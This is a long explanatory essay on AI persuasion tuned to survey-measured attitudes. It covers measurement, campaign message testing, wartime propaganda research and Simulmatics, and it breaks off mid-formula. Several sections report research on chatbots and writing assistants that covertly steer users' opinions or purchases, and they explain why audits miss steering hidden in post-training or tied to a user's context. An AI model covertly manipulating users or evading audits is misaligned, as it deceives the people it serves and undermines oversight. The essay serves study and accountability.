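# AI persuasion tuned to measured attitudes: can it be detected, and is it legitimate?

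## Measured attitudes, persuasion and detection: the basic terms

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, today mostly chatbots, to change what people think or do. Chatbots run on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then shape how a model behaves through further training, called post-training. The company that runs a chatbot can also steer it with a system prompt, standing instructions that users usually do not see. Someone who wants the public to think better of a policy, a candidate or a brand can use either method. To find out whether it is working, they can ask people what they think and check whether the answers change, as pollsters and advertisers have done for most of a century.

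Tuning a system to those numbers raises three questions: does it change views or choices enough to matter, would anyone know, and would it be wrong? Measurement can't answer the third, because an honest argument and a lie can change a survey answer by the same amount. Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuaders, who offer reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulators, who use deception to bypass that process. Other accounts of manipulation draw the line elsewhere. The first two questions depend on measurement, and discussing them requires some vocabulary.

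### From an attitude to a number

An attitude is a person's evaluation of something, such as a policy, a candidate, or a product. Nobody can observe an attitude directly, but what a person says about a topic is an index of it. In *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928), L. L. Thurstone addressed the objection that attitudes are too complex to put on a scale. He replied that a table is complex too, yet people measure its height without claiming to have described the whole table. His laborious method was to collect statements about a topic such as pacifism and space them along a line so that equal distances stood for equal differences in attitude. A person's place on the line was the average position of the statements they endorsed.

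Most surveys now use a quicker method. The respondent reads a sentence such as "The city should make its buses free" and ticks one of five boxes, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researcher codes the boxes 1 to 5 and often averages several such items. The resulting score is a measured attitude. Some studies use a scale from 0 to 100 instead. Both versions skip the problem Thurstone thought was central, which was establishing a unit of measurement. Averaging the codes assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, and this assumption matters when there is a vote.

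### From two sets of numbers to an effect

Researchers measure a message's persuasive effect by randomly choosing who gets it. Comparing the same people's answers before and after the message is not enough, because other things happen in between. In a randomized experiment, one group might talk to a chatbot that argues for free buses, while a control group talks to it about gardening. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so the difference between their average answers afterwards estimates the persuasive effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used this definition in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports experiments with 76,977 British participants. Those were survey experiments, in which people encountered the persuasion inside a questionnaire they were paid to complete. In a field experiment, people encounter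 it in ordinary life or ordinary use.

In this invented case, a chatbot has argued for free buses in conversations with half of a large sample. The table shows the answers per hundred people in each group.

| Answer | Code | Control group | After the chatbot's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 1 | 15 | 12 |
| Disagree | 2 | 20 | 21 |
| Neither | 3 | 25 | 24 |
| Agree | 4 | 25 | 26 |
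| Strongly agree | 5 | 15 | 17 |

The average answer is 3.05 in the control group and 3.15 in the other group, so the effect is 0.10 scale points. Ten people in every hundred moving up by one box would produce the same effect. To compare this with a study that used a different scale, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of answers. The control group's SD is 1.28, so the effect is 0.10 / 1.28, or about 0.08 SD. If the council held a referendum and only people who ticked 4 or 5 voted yes, support would be 40% in the control group and 43% in the other group, a gain of three percentage points.

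The same 0.10 rise in the average could have come with a gain in support other than three points. If all ten movers had gone from "neither" to "agree", the proposal would have gained ten points. If they had all gone from "strongly disagree" to "disagree", it would have gained nothing, though the average would have risen just as much. A reported shift in attitudes therefore isn't enough to work out the change in votes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports one effect in all three units. The study had a chatbot argue openly against people's positions on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. One conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, which was 0.49 points on a five-point scale and 21 percentage points in a hypothetical yes/no vote.

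The term "percentage point" is easy to misread. Hackenburg and colleagues use it for one unit on their 0-to-100 agreement scale, so a shift of 10 does not mean that ten people in a hundred changed sides. Simon illustrates such a shift with someone who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaves lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

Detecting small effects also requires large samples. With only a hundred people in each group, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.18 scale points between the groups, nearly twice the effect in the table. Researchers would need roughly 2,600 people per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the 0.10-point effect by the usual statistical standard.

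### The tuning loop

Anyone who can measure an effect can also chase it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Measure the attitudes of a sample of people.
2. Predict what would move them.
3. Generate messages.
4. Select the messages that do best, in a test or in the prediction.
5. Measure again, and use the result to improve the next round of predictions.

Campaigns were testing messages on survey respondents before they had chatbots. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzes data from Swayable, a company that runs such tests. In 2018 and 2020, 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns used Swayable to test 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Humans wrote the advertisements, and the campaigns could then spend their money on the ones that tested best. The researchers coded each advertisement for tone, messenger, emotional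 appeal, use of facts and other features that consultants and academics consider important, but these features predicted little about which advertisements would persuade people. Features associated with success in the 2018 races were not associated with it in comparable 2020 races, so campaigns had to test their advertisements to learn which ones worked.

What they gain from testing depends on how much the candidates differ. In the 2020 presidential race the average advertisement moved vote choice in the survey by 0.8 percentage points, and the true effects had a standard deviation of 0.3 around that average. If effects follow a bell curve and the test is perfect, the best of *n* advertisements has an expected effect of

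0.8 + 0.3 × *m*(*n*),

where *m*(*n*) is how far the best of *n* random draws lies above the mean, in standard deviations. For five advertisements *m* is about 1.16, for twelve 1.63 and for a hundred 2.51. The expected winner thus moves votes by 1.15, 1.3 and 1.55 points respectively. Going from one draft to twelve buys about half a point; the next 88 drafts buy half as much again. In 2018, when the average was 2.3 points and the spread 1.4 (the figure in the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*), the best of twelve would have reached about 4.6. Real tests are noisy, so real gains are smaller.

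AI makes it cheap to draft and rank messages, the middle of the loop. A language model can write a hundred drafts for almost no money, and a second model can rank them without a new panel of respondents. Hackenburg and colleagues trained such a ranking model, called a reward model, on measured changes of opinion. At each turn of a conversation, their system drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, which no advertising tester could have done while the voter waited.

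Language models have cut the cost of writing messages almost to zero, but the costs of measuring attitudes and delivering messages have not fallen in the same way. Measuring attitudes still takes people, unless simulated respondents can stand in for them. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching voters, persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is modest compared with the fall in the cost of writing.

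### Why a survey answer is an imperfect target

The loop targets answers, and Thurstone had already listed several reasons why answers can differ from attitudes. People shade what they say out of courtesy, or hide views that might get them into trouble. Wording also affects answers. *SurveyMan* (2014), a paper on finding faults in questionnaires, cites a 2005 survey in which 51% favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives" and 44% favoured letting them assist such patients "in committing suicide". That seven-point gap, which arose without any persuasion, is more than twice the effect of the invented chatbot.

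Respondents may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which methodologists call a demand effect. Guessing is fairly common. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment around the 2024 US elections, 73% of respondents listed the effect of creators on political attitudes among the study's likely purposes. Changing answers to match the guess seems rarer. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, replicated five experiments with more than 12,000 people. Telling some of them what the researchers expected did not change the results, and even offering money for the expected answer had no consistent effect. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately induced demand in 11 standard tasks and found that the bounds on its influence averaged 0.13 SD. De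 Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the later evidence and also conclude that the potential impact is limited.

So demand effects are a poor explanation for a shift of 0.36 SD, but a plausible one for a shift of 0.08 SD. Mummolo and Peterson's results also may not apply to tuned messages, because they tested ordinary experimental materials that nobody had optimised against the answers. Whoever runs a tuning loop keeps any message that raises the score, including one that only makes disagreement feel rude, and the score alone can't show whether attitudes changed.

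Effects fade, too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained a month after participants talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Effects are also smaller in the field than in surveys. For the less prominent races of 2020, Hewitt and colleagues calculated that an advertisement's effect in the field was about a hundredth of its effect in the survey.

People also don't necessarily act on the answers they give, and Thurstone declined to claim that they would. In the creators experiment, 28% of participants said they had voted when turnout records showed that they had not. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that chatbots could get people to sign real petitions, but that the versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. A system tuned on attitudes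 may therefore not be very good at getting people to act.

### Who could find out

Detecting hidden influence can mean that the target notices it, that an outsider finds a pattern in what the system says, or that its effect shows up in opinion or sales data. Each kind of detection relies on different evidence, so one can succeed while the others fail.

The target sees only one conversation and has nothing to compare it with. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025), people wrote about public controversies with an autocomplete tool whose suggestions favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards the tool's position, and a majority were unaware of the bias. *Reactive Writers* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 people about writing with AI and an analysis of 1,291 writing sessions. The writers felt in full control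 because they could, in principle, always edit the text, but the suggestions were setting the direction of what they wrote. People are harder to persuade when they suspect a slant. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT was less persuasive to participants who had read a warning that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed.

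An outside auditor can put the same question to a chatbot a thousand times, put it to rival systems, and repeat the test after every update. Suppose a chatbot recommends free buses in 70 of 100 answers about city budgets, up from 40 last month. No single user would find the recommendation odd, but an auditor would see the change. If the steering is in the system prompt, somebody could leak the text or a regulator could demand it, but steering added in post-training leaves no such text, so the auditor has only the outputs. Audits miss steering that depends on something the auditor has not reproduced, such as a user's location, a long history of earlier chats, or a topic that nobody thought to test. An auditor who finds a slant still does not know whether it changed anyone's mind.

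Opinion and sales data bear directly on that, but outsiders will find them hard to interpret. Three extra votes in a hundred is about the margin of error of a single poll of 1,000 people, and a campaign, a strike or a fare rise could explain it just as well. The effect in the bus example was visible only because there was a control group, which an outsider does not have. Purchase data are noisier still. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large field experiments with American retailers and brokerages and found that the spread of individual customers' spending was commonly ten times the average. At that ratio, an advertiser would need more than 600,000 customers in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 5% rise in sales.

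Large effects are easy to detect if someone has run a randomised comparison. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had people choose a book using either a search engine or a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles. Most noticed no steering, yet 61.2% of the chatbot's users picked a sponsored book, compared with 22.4% of those who searched. A company that runs such a comparison on its own customers would have both figures, but its customers would not see them.

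## Wartime opinion surveys and film experiments

In 1940 Britain's Ministry of Information wrote propaganda for the British public, measured how people responded and kept most of the results within the government. Its Home Intelligence division, under the BBC producer Mary Adams, was responsible for finding out what people thought.

Adams described that job in January 1940, in the Ministry of Information's *Memorandum on the Functions of Home Intelligence*. The division was to supply a steady flow of information about public opinion, so that the Ministry could plan its publicity and test whether it worked. It was also to track morale. Adams acknowledged that authorities had not yet agreed on how to test attitudes, and that nobody properly understood how saying, doing and thinking relate to each other. She wanted the public and all the political parties to know what the work was for, but saw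 no need to tell them how it was done. She also saw a drawback in the Ministry hiring its own interviewers, because people would know who had sent them.

### What the British surveys collected

Home Intelligence reported on the public mood daily from May to September 1940, then weekly until the end of 1944. The early reports relied heavily on Mass Observation, a private research group that interviewed people and recorded casual conversation. According to MOI Digital's *User Guide* to an online edition of the reports, later sources included police duty rooms, BBC listener research, and postal and telephone censorship. The Ministry therefore learned some people's opinions just from their letters and phone calls.

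The Wartime Social Survey worked openly. Its paid interviewers went door to door asking representative samples standard questions, usually because a government department wanted the answers. Duff Cooper, the Minister of Information, gave the House of Commons examples in August 1940, according to Hansard (1940), the official record of debates. The Ministry of Food had wanted to know whether households would fetch their own milk if it cost a little less, and 69% said they would. The ministry also ran radio talks on wartime cooking. The survey found that better-off people were more likely to hear the talks, but poorer people were more likely to try the recipes. The ministry could then look for other ways to reach poorer households.

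The Ministry did not always use the information it had. In July 1940 it launched the "Silent Column", a campaign against rumour and defeatist talk, which the public disliked so much that the government soon dropped it. One MP cited the episode as proof that the surveys were useless. Cooper admitted that Home Intelligence had advised against the campaign and that the Ministry had overlooked the advice.

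By the autumn of 1941 the division's staff had firmer views about what worked, which they set out in a secret Ministry of Information paper, *Home Front Propaganda*. They concluded that people would listen to explanations but not to exhortations that conflicted with common sense. A campaign to get people to carry gas masks had failed because the public reasoned that German aircraft were busy in Russia, and that the government would make carrying masks compulsory if a gas attack were imminent. People had blacked out their windows when the law required it, but had ignored publicity urging them to wear something white in the dark. Where results were essential, the staff recommended legislation, with propaganda to explain the reasons for it.

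For the campaigns that remained, they proposed something close to the tuning loop. Regional officers would collect people's reasons for resisting a request ("resistances" in the paper), and the Survey would measure how common each was. The Ministry would choose between an explanation and an emotional appeal, and a further survey would show whether the campaign had worked. The research before a campaign would take less than three weeks.

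It is hard to tell how much difference this made. The staff called their conclusions extremely tentative and admitted that the division had until recently lacked the means to assess campaigns. The Wartime Social Survey's *Public Attitudes to Government Instructions* found in spring 1942 that 72.4% of people could name something the government was asking them to do. That figure measures awareness, and without a control group it can't show persuasion. The Past's *Information at War* recounts that campaigns moved away from exhortation under Brendan Bracken, who took over the Ministry in July 1941. The change fits the division's advice, but Bracken may have had other reasons for it.

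The government also set itself a harder target than most persuaders do. When 49% of interviewees said they had read a leaflet on what to do in an invasion, the staff considered that a failure, because everyone needed to know the instructions. An advertiser would have been very pleased with that figure, and a party in a close election can win with a shift of two or three points.

### "Cooper's Snoopers"

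The interviewers had been working for about two and a half months when newspapers discovered them at the end of July 1940. The *Daily Herald* wrote of Gestapo techniques, and the interviewers became known as "Cooper's Snoopers". Cooper told the Commons (Hansard, *war time social survey*) that there were about 60 interviewers, that the Ministry never received the names of the people they interviewed, and that "This is not spying". The MP Archibald Southby was dissatisfied and secured a debate for the following evening.

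Southby argued that harassed householders could not tell whether the law obliged them to answer. He also said that asking questions was a way of influencing people, and that officials in Germany had first asked people which newspaper they read and then told them which one to read. Geoffrey Mander did not object to businesses or political parties surveying opinion, but thought it dangerous for a government to pay people to do it. A. P. Herbert asked whether people would answer a government interviewer frankly, since if they would not, the surveys were inaccurate as well as intrusive.

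Richard Acland defended the surveys on the condition that Parliament as a whole could see the results. Joseph Goebbels, the German propaganda minister, also studied public opinion to decide where to direct his propaganda, and Acland argued that a democratic government could not legitimately collect the same information without giving Parliament that access. Cooper agreed to show reports to members who came to the Ministry, but would not lay them before the House. Acland's condition concerned access to the data rather than the content of the messages. The American publicist Edward Bernays, who defended the "engineering of consent" after the war, was by contrast content for the persuader alone to hold such research.

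Most householders don't seem to have shared the newspapers' anger. Cooper said that 2% of those visited had objected. Acland quoted figures from the *Daily Mail*, one of the hostile papers, in which 2% slammed the door, 10% declined to answer and 88% were willing to talk. These figures are evidence against mass resentment, but they don't settle Southby's point, because someone who thinks an official has a right to an answer may well give one politely.

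The row was about the visible part of the system. Herbert and Mander repeatedly asked about Mass Observation, and Cooper replied that the Ministry had "once or twice" asked it for statistics. In fact the Ministry employed Mass Observation during 1940 and 1941 and based the general comments in its early reports on the group's work. Cooper also rejected a suggestion that nurses might report what their patients were thinking, because it would look like espionage, yet his division came to use what censors learned from private letters and telephone calls. Three weeks after the debate, another MP asked that interviewers be instructed to show their letter of authorisation (Hansard, 1940). This would have helped people interviewed at home but not those whose mail censors had opened.

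### The Office of War Information

In the United States, the dispute was over messages. President Roosevelt created the Office of War Information on 13 June 1942 by merging several agencies, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*. Like the British Ministry, it combined publicity with opinion research, and its records include those of a Surveys Division. Government surveys, many confidential, helped officials decide what the public needed to hear. After Pearl Harbor, researchers found that some Americans wanted to fight only to defend American territory, and that others thought the British were cowardly and had dragged the country into the war.

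Congress cut nearly all funding for the agency's domestic propaganda in 1943. The Cold War Radio Museum, a website hostile to the agency, reports that members of both parties accused it of promoting Roosevelt and spreading Soviet propaganda. Republicans had complained about a magazine that praised the president, and southern Democrats about a pamphlet on Black Americans' part in the war. Both were published openly, so members could read them and object to particular pages. The surveys behind them drew much less attention. Neither Parliament nor Congress said much about hidden measurement, because the public knew little about it and critics could not yet point to a message whose source the government had concealed.

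### The Army's film experiments

Officials could learn from the surveys what people thought, but not whether a particular message had changed their opinions. The US Army could find out because it could choose which soldiers saw a film. Its Research Branch collected soldiers' opinions, mostly through anonymous questionnaires, and an Experimental Section of psychologists tested the Army's films and radio programmes. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield (1949) reported the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication*.

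Their most detailed example was *The Battle of Britain*, one of the "Why We Fight" films that explained the war to recruits. It told how the Royal Air Force had held off the Germans in 1940, and the Army hoped it would raise soldiers' opinion of the British and their own willingness to fight. Some companies saw the film during ordinary training and others did not. In one version of the experiment, the men filled in questionnaires before and after, and in another only afterwards, in case the first questionnaire had put them on their guard. The researchers presented the questionnaires as a general survey of soldiers' opinions and did not mention the connection to the film. The library catalogue's description of *Experiments on mass communication* lists as a strength that these conditions kept the men from knowing they were in an experiment.

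The film taught facts very well. Among men who had seen it, 78% knew that German bombers had failed to destroy British planes on the ground because the British had scattered them around the edges of their airfields, compared with 21% of the control group. Opinions about events shown in the film changed less, and general opinions of the British changed less still. Hovland and colleagues found no reliable effect on willingness to serve, which was the purpose of the whole programme, so measuring only knowledge would have greatly overstated the film's success.

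In early 1945 the Army worried that soldiers expected Japan to collapse soon after Germany did. For another experiment, the researchers made two radio programmes arguing that the war in the Pacific would last at least two more years. One gave only the arguments for a long war, while the other also mentioned the arguments against. Before the broadcasts, just under 40% of the men expected the Pacific war to last more than a year and a half after Germany's defeat. After either programme, 59% did, while the figure hardly changed in a control group.

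The identical averages hid large differences between groups of men. The table gives the net effect, which is the percentage of men who lengthened their estimate minus the percentage who shortened it.

| Group of soldiers | One-sided programme | Two-sided programme |
|---|---|---|
| Had expected a short war | 36 | 48 |
| Had already expected a long war | 52 | 23 |
| Had not finished high school | 46 | 31 |
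| Had finished high school | 35 | 49 |

A broadcaster has to choose one version for everybody. If the pattern held, someone who knew each man's schooling or existing opinion could have chosen the better version for him and gained more than ten points in every row. The results come from one topic and fairly small groups, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they show why a persuader would want to measure attitudes before the message as well as after it.

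The two-sided programme also had a weakness. Neither version mentioned that the Soviet Union might help to defeat Japan, but more men noticed the omission in the two-sided one. They had been told it would consider both sides, which gave them a reason to look for what was missing.

### The delayed effect

The researchers tested *The Battle of Britain* again to see how long its effects lasted, questioning some companies five days after the film and others after nine weeks. The men forgot many of the facts, but some of their opinions had moved further towards the film's position after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland and his colleagues called this the "sleeper effect".

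They suggested that soldiers might at first have discounted the film because they suspected the Army's motives, and later remembered the argument but forgotten where it came from. The film did have smaller effects on men who thought it was propaganda. But that comparison cannot establish that suspicion was the cause, because men who already disagreed with the film would have been more likely to call it propaganda.

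Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. One on atomic submarines was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Students were more persuaded by the trusted sources right after reading, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later, partly because agreement with the articles from distrusted sources had risen. Later researchers had trouble reproducing this delayed rise, known as the sleeper effect, and got it most reliably when people learned about the doubtful source after reading the message. The finding that people are less persuaded by a distrusted source at first has held up better, and a persuader can avoid this disadvantage by hiding who is speaking. If the disadvantage fades with time, a label such as "paid for by" gives people the most protection right after they read it.

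### Few conversions in Ohio

While the Army was finding that a film could change some opinions quickly, a study of voters suggested that opinions were harder to change. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet followed the 1940 presidential campaign in Erie County, Ohio, and published their findings as *The People's Choice*. They interviewed a panel of about 600 people every month from May to November. They interviewed comparison groups less often, to check whether the repeated questions were changing people's answers.

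Only 8% of the panel switched from one party to the other during the campaign. For just over half, the campaign reinforced a choice they had made by May, and another 14% went from undecided to the party their background would have predicted. Republicans and Democrats each mostly read and listened to their own party's material. People who changed their minds often mentioned conversations with someone they knew.

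The researchers had no control group that had missed the campaign, so these percentages don't measure its persuasive effect. If a party's speeches kept a loyal voter from drifting away, for example, the panel would have recorded no change. In the foreword to Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* (1983), Maxwell McCombs also points out that some of the findings hold only for a time before television, when the great majority of voters identified strongly with a party.

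### Why experiments find more than surveys

By the late 1950s, experiments and surveys seemed to contradict each other. Experiments often changed the opinions of a third to a half of their audience, while surveys of real campaigns found that few people changed. Hovland, who had spent his career on experiments, argued in 1959 that both could be right because they studied different situations. The table lists his main reasons, each with a question to ask about any later study.

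| What differs | In a typical experiment | In a typical survey of a real campaign | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Captive: opponents hear the message too | People choose, and mostly choose what they agree with | Would these people have met the message, and stayed with it, if nobody had paid or ordered them to? |
| Issue | The researcher picks one on which a message might change minds | Often a lasting commitment, such as a party | How firmly did people hold the view beforehand? |
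| Timing | Measurement soon after the message | Measurement weeks or months later | How long did the researchers wait? |
| Source | A teacher or institution seems to vouch for the message | Often an open partisan | Who did people think was speaking, and did they trust them? |
| Other people | Participants answer before discussing it | Friends, family and opponents reply | Could anyone argue back before the measurement? |
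| Participants | Often students | A cross-section of the public | Who took part? |
| What counts as the message | A single communication | A whole campaign | What exactly are the researchers comparing? |

A film can have little effect even on a captive audience. The soldiers had to watch *The Battle of Britain*, but it had no measurable effect on their willingness to fight. Self-selection can also make a campaign look more effective than it was. If Republicans listen to more Republican speeches, listeners will favour the Republicans in a survey even if no speech changed a vote. Hovland concluded that researchers needed both surveys and experiments, and later work on radio and television has combined them in ways he could not.

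Most survey experiments with chatbots fall in the table's experimental column, because researchers ask for opinions straight after the conversation and nobody else is there to argue. The 2026 field experiment by Velez and colleagues changed several of these conditions by spreading covert persuasion over eight weeks of ordinary use. Of these conditions, hidden steering most changes how the audience is selected. A Democrat in Erie County could recognise a Republican speech and turn off the radio, but someone asking a chatbot for help with a letter gets no warning that its answers favour one side.

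## Simulated electorates: Simulmatics in 1960 and language models today

In 1959 Ed Greenfield, a New York advertising man who wanted the Democrats to win back the White House, founded the Simulmatics Corporation to test political messages on a computer model of the voters. The US Army had needed companies of soldiers to test a film, and Britain's Survey had needed householders willing to answer the door. The social scientists who joined Greenfield included Ithiel de Sola Pool of MIT and Robert Abelson of Yale.

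Newton Minow, an adviser to the Democrats' previous candidate, saw the proposal that year and wrote that the scheme could not work, was immoral and "should be declared illegal". GPB's *If Then*, a review of Jill Lepore's history of the company, recounts the exchange. Minow's first two objections are in tension, since the scheme could do little harm if it didn't work.

### 480 kinds of voter

Simulmatics built its model from old Gallup and Roper polls, which held interviews with more than 100,000 people, and did no polling of its own for it. The team sorted the respondents into 480 types, such as "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female", and the pollsters' questions into 52 clusters, each covering an issue such as McCarthyism or the hydrogen bomb. For every type and every cluster, the computer stored how many people had been for, against or undecided.

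A hundred thousand interviews came to only about 200 per type, and each poll had asked about only a few of the issues. To get results for individual states, the team assumed that people of one type would behave alike anywhere in their region, and modeled each state as a mixture of types in the proportions that lived there.

To simulate a campaign, the researchers wrote rules for how each type of voter would react. When they studied Kennedy's Catholicism, they focused on voters whose party and religion gave them reasons to support different candidates. Protestant Democrats might desert Kennedy, so the program subtracted the share of each type who had told pollsters they would not vote for a Catholic. Catholic Republicans might cross over to him. According to Digital Trends, punching the cards took a very long time, but the team could then get an answer in about 40 minutes.

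The team could use the polls to learn what people thought, but the researchers made the rules for how those people would react, and those rules determined the result.

### The advice to Kennedy

The company's first report, for the Democratic National Committee, was about Black voters. The company concluded that the party could win back those who had switched to the Republicans only by taking a stronger position on civil rights. It then wrote three reports for the Kennedy campaign in the summer of 1960.

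The company advised Kennedy to confront anti-Catholic prejudice openly. It reasoned, in a passage that the Chicago Boyz blog post *Summer Rerun* (2018) quotes, that most of the Protestants who would leave him over his faith had already left. A bitter public argument would therefore lose him few more votes, and it might win over Catholics and others who resented bigotry. In the simulation, Kennedy lost 11 states with 122 electoral votes and gained six with 132. The net gain was only ten votes, so a mistake about one state the size of Wisconsin, which had 12, would have turned it into a net loss.

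*The Simulmatics Project* (Pool and Abelson, 1961) compared the simulation with the election results. Outside the South, the model's state figures correlated at 0.82 with Kennedy's actual share of the vote, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match and 0 no relationship. This was impressive for a model that used no political data from after 1958. But a correlation can be high partly because the model ranked Massachusetts above Kansas, which anyone could have done using the previous election's results. It also can't show whether the advice was good, because we can't observe how Kennedy would have done if he had kept quiet about his religion.

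The Simulmatics team had wanted issue clusters that would hold for the decade before 1960 and the decade after it. Abelson (1978), in *Memorandum of Interest*, called this part of the work "an obvious failure". The Catholic issue was almost entirely new, and if the team had collected its polls in 1955, it would have had no data on the issue.

### Did the campaign use it?

John Kennedy spoke about his faith to Protestant ministers in Houston less than three weeks after his brother Robert received the report on religion. The timing fits the company's story, but Kennedy had already given a speech on the subject to newspaper editors in April, and Lepore found that much of the company's advice was common wisdom among the people around him. She gives the company more credit on civil rights. Its conclusion there may look obvious, but in her view it arguably took a $65,000 computer study to make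 the case.

Both sides had reasons to distort the truth. Simulmatics had a product to sell and claimed credit for the victory. Kennedy's press secretary, Pierre Salinger, said that the campaign had not used the machine and that nobody had made the studies for it. The second claim is hard to believe, given the three reports. The surviving evidence doesn't settle whether the reports changed anything Kennedy did.

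The public learned about the "People Machine" from *Harper's Magazine* in late December 1960. According to *Before Google and Facebook* (Mnookin, 2020), the article described a top-secret computer that had orchestrated Kennedy's narrow win. The article's author, Thomas Morgan, was presented as a freelance writer but worked for Simulmatics. The article quoted the political scientist Harold Lasswell, who called the project the A-bomb of the social sciences. The Computer History Museum's *The People Machine* reports near-universal condemnation, partly because the company had categorised people like things.

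Voters could not have noticed Simulmatics' work. The people in its data bank had answered a pollster's questions years earlier, without knowing that a campaign would reuse their answers. The work became public because the company wanted customers. It even gave Eugene Burdick access to confidential files, hoping his novel would be good publicity. Burdick was a political scientist who had declined to join the firm, partly on ethical grounds. His novel, *The 480* (1964), warned about computers in politics and hurt the company's reputation.

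### Vietnam and bankruptcy

Greenfield took Simulmatics public in 1961 and offered its predictions to almost anyone. The research institute Data & Society lists Colgate-Palmolive and Ralston Purina among the clients. In 1962 the *New York Times* hired the company to help with its election coverage, and Library Journal's *If Then* describes the result as a shambles. Lyndon Johnson's campaign turned the company down in 1964.

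The Defense Department then paid Simulmatics to study how to win over villagers in South Vietnam. Most of its researchers spoke no Vietnamese and relied on students from Saigon to interpret. Villagers had little reason to speak frankly to strangers working for the American military, so their answers were probably unreliable. The Pentagon ended the work in the late 1960s. In the United States, the company tried to forecast riots, and according to Publishers Weekly's *If Then*, it once wrongly predicted that one would break out at 11 p.m. on a particular Sunday.

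Simulmatics went bankrupt in 1970. Lepore blames scarce data, weak models and slow computers, but argues that the company's ambition outlived it. In *SimPolitics*, McKelvey (2026) treats Simulmatics as a minor part of the history, arguing that databases and direct mail did far more to change American campaigns. He recommends asking how any new AI product differs from the last thing called AI.

### A language model on a news diet

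Unlike the People Machine, a language model does not need someone to write a rule for each type of voter. It is trained on a large amount of what people say, and researchers can ask it to answer a survey question as a particular group would. *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (Chu, Andreas and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this idea in which the group was the audience of a news outlet.

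They started with BERT, a fairly small model that fills in missing words. Its training text was Wikipedia and a collection of books, so any information it had about COVID-19 had to come from the news they gave it. The procedure had four steps.

1. Collect a week of coronavirus coverage from one outlet: CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or National Public Radio. A typical week of online news had 384 articles.
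2. Train a copy of BERT on that coverage.
3. Rewrite a survey question as a sentence with a gap, such as "The coronavirus outbreak is a ___ threat to the health of the U.S. population", and read off the probability the model gives to "major" and to "minor".
4. Compare those figures with the share of the outlet's audience who gave each answer in a national survey by the Pew Research Center.

In step 3, the researchers added up the probabilities of a word and its synonyms, then divided the sum by the probability that the original BERT gave to the word. For a sentence saying that closing most businesses was "necessary", the original BERT gave that word a probability of 0.188. Suppose that a model trained on one outlet gave 0.25 to "necessary" and a total of 0.07 to synonyms such as "required". The score would be 0.32 / 0.188, or 1.7. The researchers would then expect a larger share of that outlet's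 audience to choose "necessary" than if the score were 1.

They repeated the exercise with the University of Michigan's monthly surveys of consumer confidence, using a month of economic news each time. The table gives the correlations between scores and survey answers.

| Test | Correlation |
|---|---|
| COVID-19, full method | 0.46 |
| BERT without any news | 0.27 |
| A simpler statistical model trained on the news | 0.24 |
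| Full method, but without synonyms | 0.19 |
| Questions reworded with similar words | 0.50 |
| Questions translated into Dutch and back | 0.41 |
| Consumer confidence, all questions | 0.10 |
| How the country has been doing | 0.38 |
| How the country will do | 0.26 |
| How the respondent's own finances will do | 0.13 |
| How the respondent's own finances have been doing | −0.27 |

The news clearly helped, and the wording of the questions mattered little. Transcripts of television and radio programmes worked about as well as articles. The method was weakest, as one would expect, on people's own finances, which they know about without the news. The consumer survey didn't ask where people got their news, so the researchers had to guess from age, sex, region and education.

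Predictions for COVID-19 were still off by about 23 percentage points when Chu and colleagues used the scores to predict the share choosing each answer. Adding each audience's demographics and how closely it followed the news reduced the error only to 22 points. In that fuller analysis, the score's estimated effect was zero when 39% of an audience followed the coverage very closely and grew as that share rose, so the score helped only for attentive audiences.

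The researchers also report that the scores kept their predictive power after they controlled for age, education, race and sex. But four audiences in four surveys give at most 16 demographic profiles, which is very few for separating an outlet's influence from existing differences among the people who choose it. Fox viewers may have thought the virus a minor threat because Fox said so, or they may have watched Fox because they already thought so. Chu and colleagues say they did not measure causes. This doesn't matter much for forecasting a poll, but a campaign that fed its own advertisement to such a model might credit the advertisement with opinions its audience already held.

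### Predicting a reaction

Two people can hold the same opinion and respond differently to the same argument. Economists describe this with a formula that Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, used to instruct language models:

odds afterwards = (odds before)^α × (strength of evidence)^β

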